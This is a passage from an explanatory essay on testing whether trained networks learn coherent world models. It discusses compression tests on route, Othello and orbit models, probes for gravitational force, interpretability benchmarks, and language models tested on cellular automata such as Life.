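The network trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97 per cent of the time. But when 1 per cent of its turns were replaced with random legal ones, its share of valid routes fell from 99 to 69 per cent, and at 10 per cent it fell to 8 per cent. The network trained on random walks still completed 97 per cent of routes when half its turns were random. A network with a compression score of 50 can therefore still behave very robustly.

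Compression and distinction depend on a cut-off, because a continuation counts as allowed only if the network gives every step a probability of at least 1 per cent. Vafa and colleagues tried other cut-offs, and *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) proposes a test that avoids cut-offs by searching for sequences on which the model fails.

The training routes made a large difference. The same pattern appeared in Othello, where the model trained on random games did well on both tests and the one trained on championship games did badly. Experiments on Life mostly use random boards, the closest equivalent to random walks. Their training data is therefore unusually favourable, and the networks may look more coherent than they would after training on a narrow selection of boards.

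A compression test would also suit Life networks that read several frames. Three live cells in an L become a 2 by 2 block, and a block does not change. Histories ending in "L, block" and "block, block" therefore end on the same board, and a network trained only on Life should predict the same future for both.

### Orbits without gravity

A year later, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested how a trained network handles a new task. They fine-tuned it on a few examples whose answers depend only on the true state of the world, then checked its answers on other inputs. If the network has learned that state, it should give the same answer for inputs that represent the same state.

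Their main example is a transformer with 109 million parameters, trained on simulated orbits from 10 million solar systems. It predicted positions almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variation that a prediction explains) above 0.9999. The researchers then fine-tuned it to output the strength of gravity and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its outputs. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none of them Newton's. In one, the force depended only on the mass of one body, not on distance. A simple method that received the true state led to Newton's law all five times.

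In Othello, different move orders can lead to the same board. The trained transformer gave such move orders the same answer far more often than chance, but no more often than a network that had never trained on games. On a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), the trained network scored 0.703 and the untrained one 0.708. This seems to conflict with the earlier interventions, which showed that Othello-GPT uses its internal board. One explanation is that the test labelled each board arbitrarily and provided only 100 examples, so the network could easily have learned to use the order of the moves instead of the board during fine-tuning. On a more natural task, saying which colour has more discs, training on games raised accuracy from 75.4 to 95.6 per cent. The network had evidently learned something about the board that helped with new tasks, even if it didn't always treat identical boards the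 same way.

### Two positions or a hundred

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu and colleagues attribute the orbit result first to the input format. Vafa and colleagues had cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins with unrelated codes, so the network had to learn which bins were close together. In the released network, a linear probe recovered the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. Liu and colleagues used plain numbers instead, and added noise to the inputs during training so that the network learned to handle its own errors.

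Even then, a network that could see 100 past positions mainly represented the shape of the orbit, as Kepler described it. When they let it see only two positions, the force became readable. The table shows approximate R² values for linear probes:

| | Network sees 2 positions | Network sees 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| gravitational force | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| shape and orientation of the ellipse | 0.9 | 0.998 |

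The network with 100 positions predicted better than the one that looked more Newtonian. A network can calculate the later positions of a planet on a fixed ellipse without simulating every step, as it can for the billiard balls in Guo and Liu's experiments.

The force probes have much the same weakness as a probe for the neighbour count. Over short time steps, a planet's acceleration is roughly

(next position − 2 × current position + previous position) / (time step)².

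The pull along each axis is approximately a weighted sum of the network's two inputs and its correct output, so a linear probe could roughly recover its direction and size even if the network never calculated a force. The total strength of the force isn't a weighted sum, so the probe for it is better evidence, but Liu and colleagues report no untrained network as a control. They also simplified the task to a single planet and a sun of fixed mass, and did not repeat the fine-tuning test. They show that a small restriction can change what a network represents, but we still don't know whether their network would apply Newton's law to a new task.

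### What small networks can establish

A single counterexample can refute a universal claim, whatever the size of the network. One small transformer that infers an unseen rule from examples refutes the claim that no transformer can, and one accurate network with an incoherent map refutes the claim that accuracy guarantees a world model. These results don't show how often the same thing happens in large networks.

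Small networks are also useful for testing interpretability tools, because researchers can compare a tool's output with a known algorithm. *Tracr* (2023) turns short programs into transformers that carry them out, so the algorithm is known. Because these transformers can differ from trained ones, *InterpBench* (2024) trains transformers to implement a known circuit while keeping their weights and activations similar to those of ordinary ones. Researchers have good reason to distrust a tool that finds the wrong circuit in these transformers, though one that finds the right circuit may still fail on a larger network.

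Life also gives researchers control that they lack with text. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (2026) trains models to predict a board exactly k steps ahead, so changing k changes the number of times the rule must be applied but not the rule itself. The models train on early steps, and a separate test uses later ones.

Findings about mechanisms are better treated as hypotheses to test in larger networks. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) does this for attention heads that attend to the previous token, which supply induction heads with their information. It follows these heads through the training of language models with 14 to 410 million parameters. The heads developed in much the same way across different random starting weights, and they developed earlier and more strongly in larger models. Their location was less consistent.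 This suggests that a larger network may have the same function in a different place. However, even 410 million parameters is small for a language model, and all of the models belong to one family.

The same approach would suit spatial induction heads. Researchers could look in a language model or video model for heads that gather a neighbourhood and match it with earlier ones, then mask those heads and check for the predicted errors. If such heads didn't exist, the result on small grids would still stand, but we would learn little from it about how larger models work.

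### Language models on cellular automata

A few studies have tested large models on automata directly. *Rethinking Visual Intelligence* (2025) fine-tuned a language model with 4 billion parameters and a video model with 5 billion on several rules, including Life. The two models needed similar numbers of examples to reach an accuracy of 0.9 on elementary rules, but the video model needed far fewer on Life-like rules, probably because an image keeps vertical neighbours next to each other and a line of text doesn't. However, 0.9 is a low threshold. If it refers to single cells, a model could reach it in Life on half-full boards by predicting that a cell will be alive whenever it has at most three live neighbours.

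CellARC, Lžičař's benchmark of one-dimensional automata with several colours, gives a model five examples of an unfamiliar rule and asks for the next answer. GPT-5 got 62.3 per cent of tokens right on tasks similar to the training set and 48.1 per cent on harder ones. A transformer with only 10 million parameters, trained for the purpose, got 58.0 and 32.4 per cent. GPT-5 was tested on only 100 tasks of each kind, so its lead on the easier ones could be chance. Vafa and colleagues' tests of language models are smaller still. In the 2024 study, GPT-4 solved every fully specified seating puzzle but scored only 21 per cent on compression, and the best of the eight models scored 53 per cent. In the 2025 study, three reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, mostly failed to predict gravitational forces from ten examples per solar system, though they had not been told that the numbers were forces.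 Newer models may do better on all of these tests.

Life is an awkward test for a language model, because the model's training text probably includes many descriptions of the rule. The model could recall the rule and apply it cell by cell, or write a short program if it is allowed to run one. Success would show that it can carry out a rule it has read about, whereas the experiments on small networks test whether a network can infer the rule from boards. A test on unfamiliar Life-like rules, given only as boards, would be a fairer comparison.
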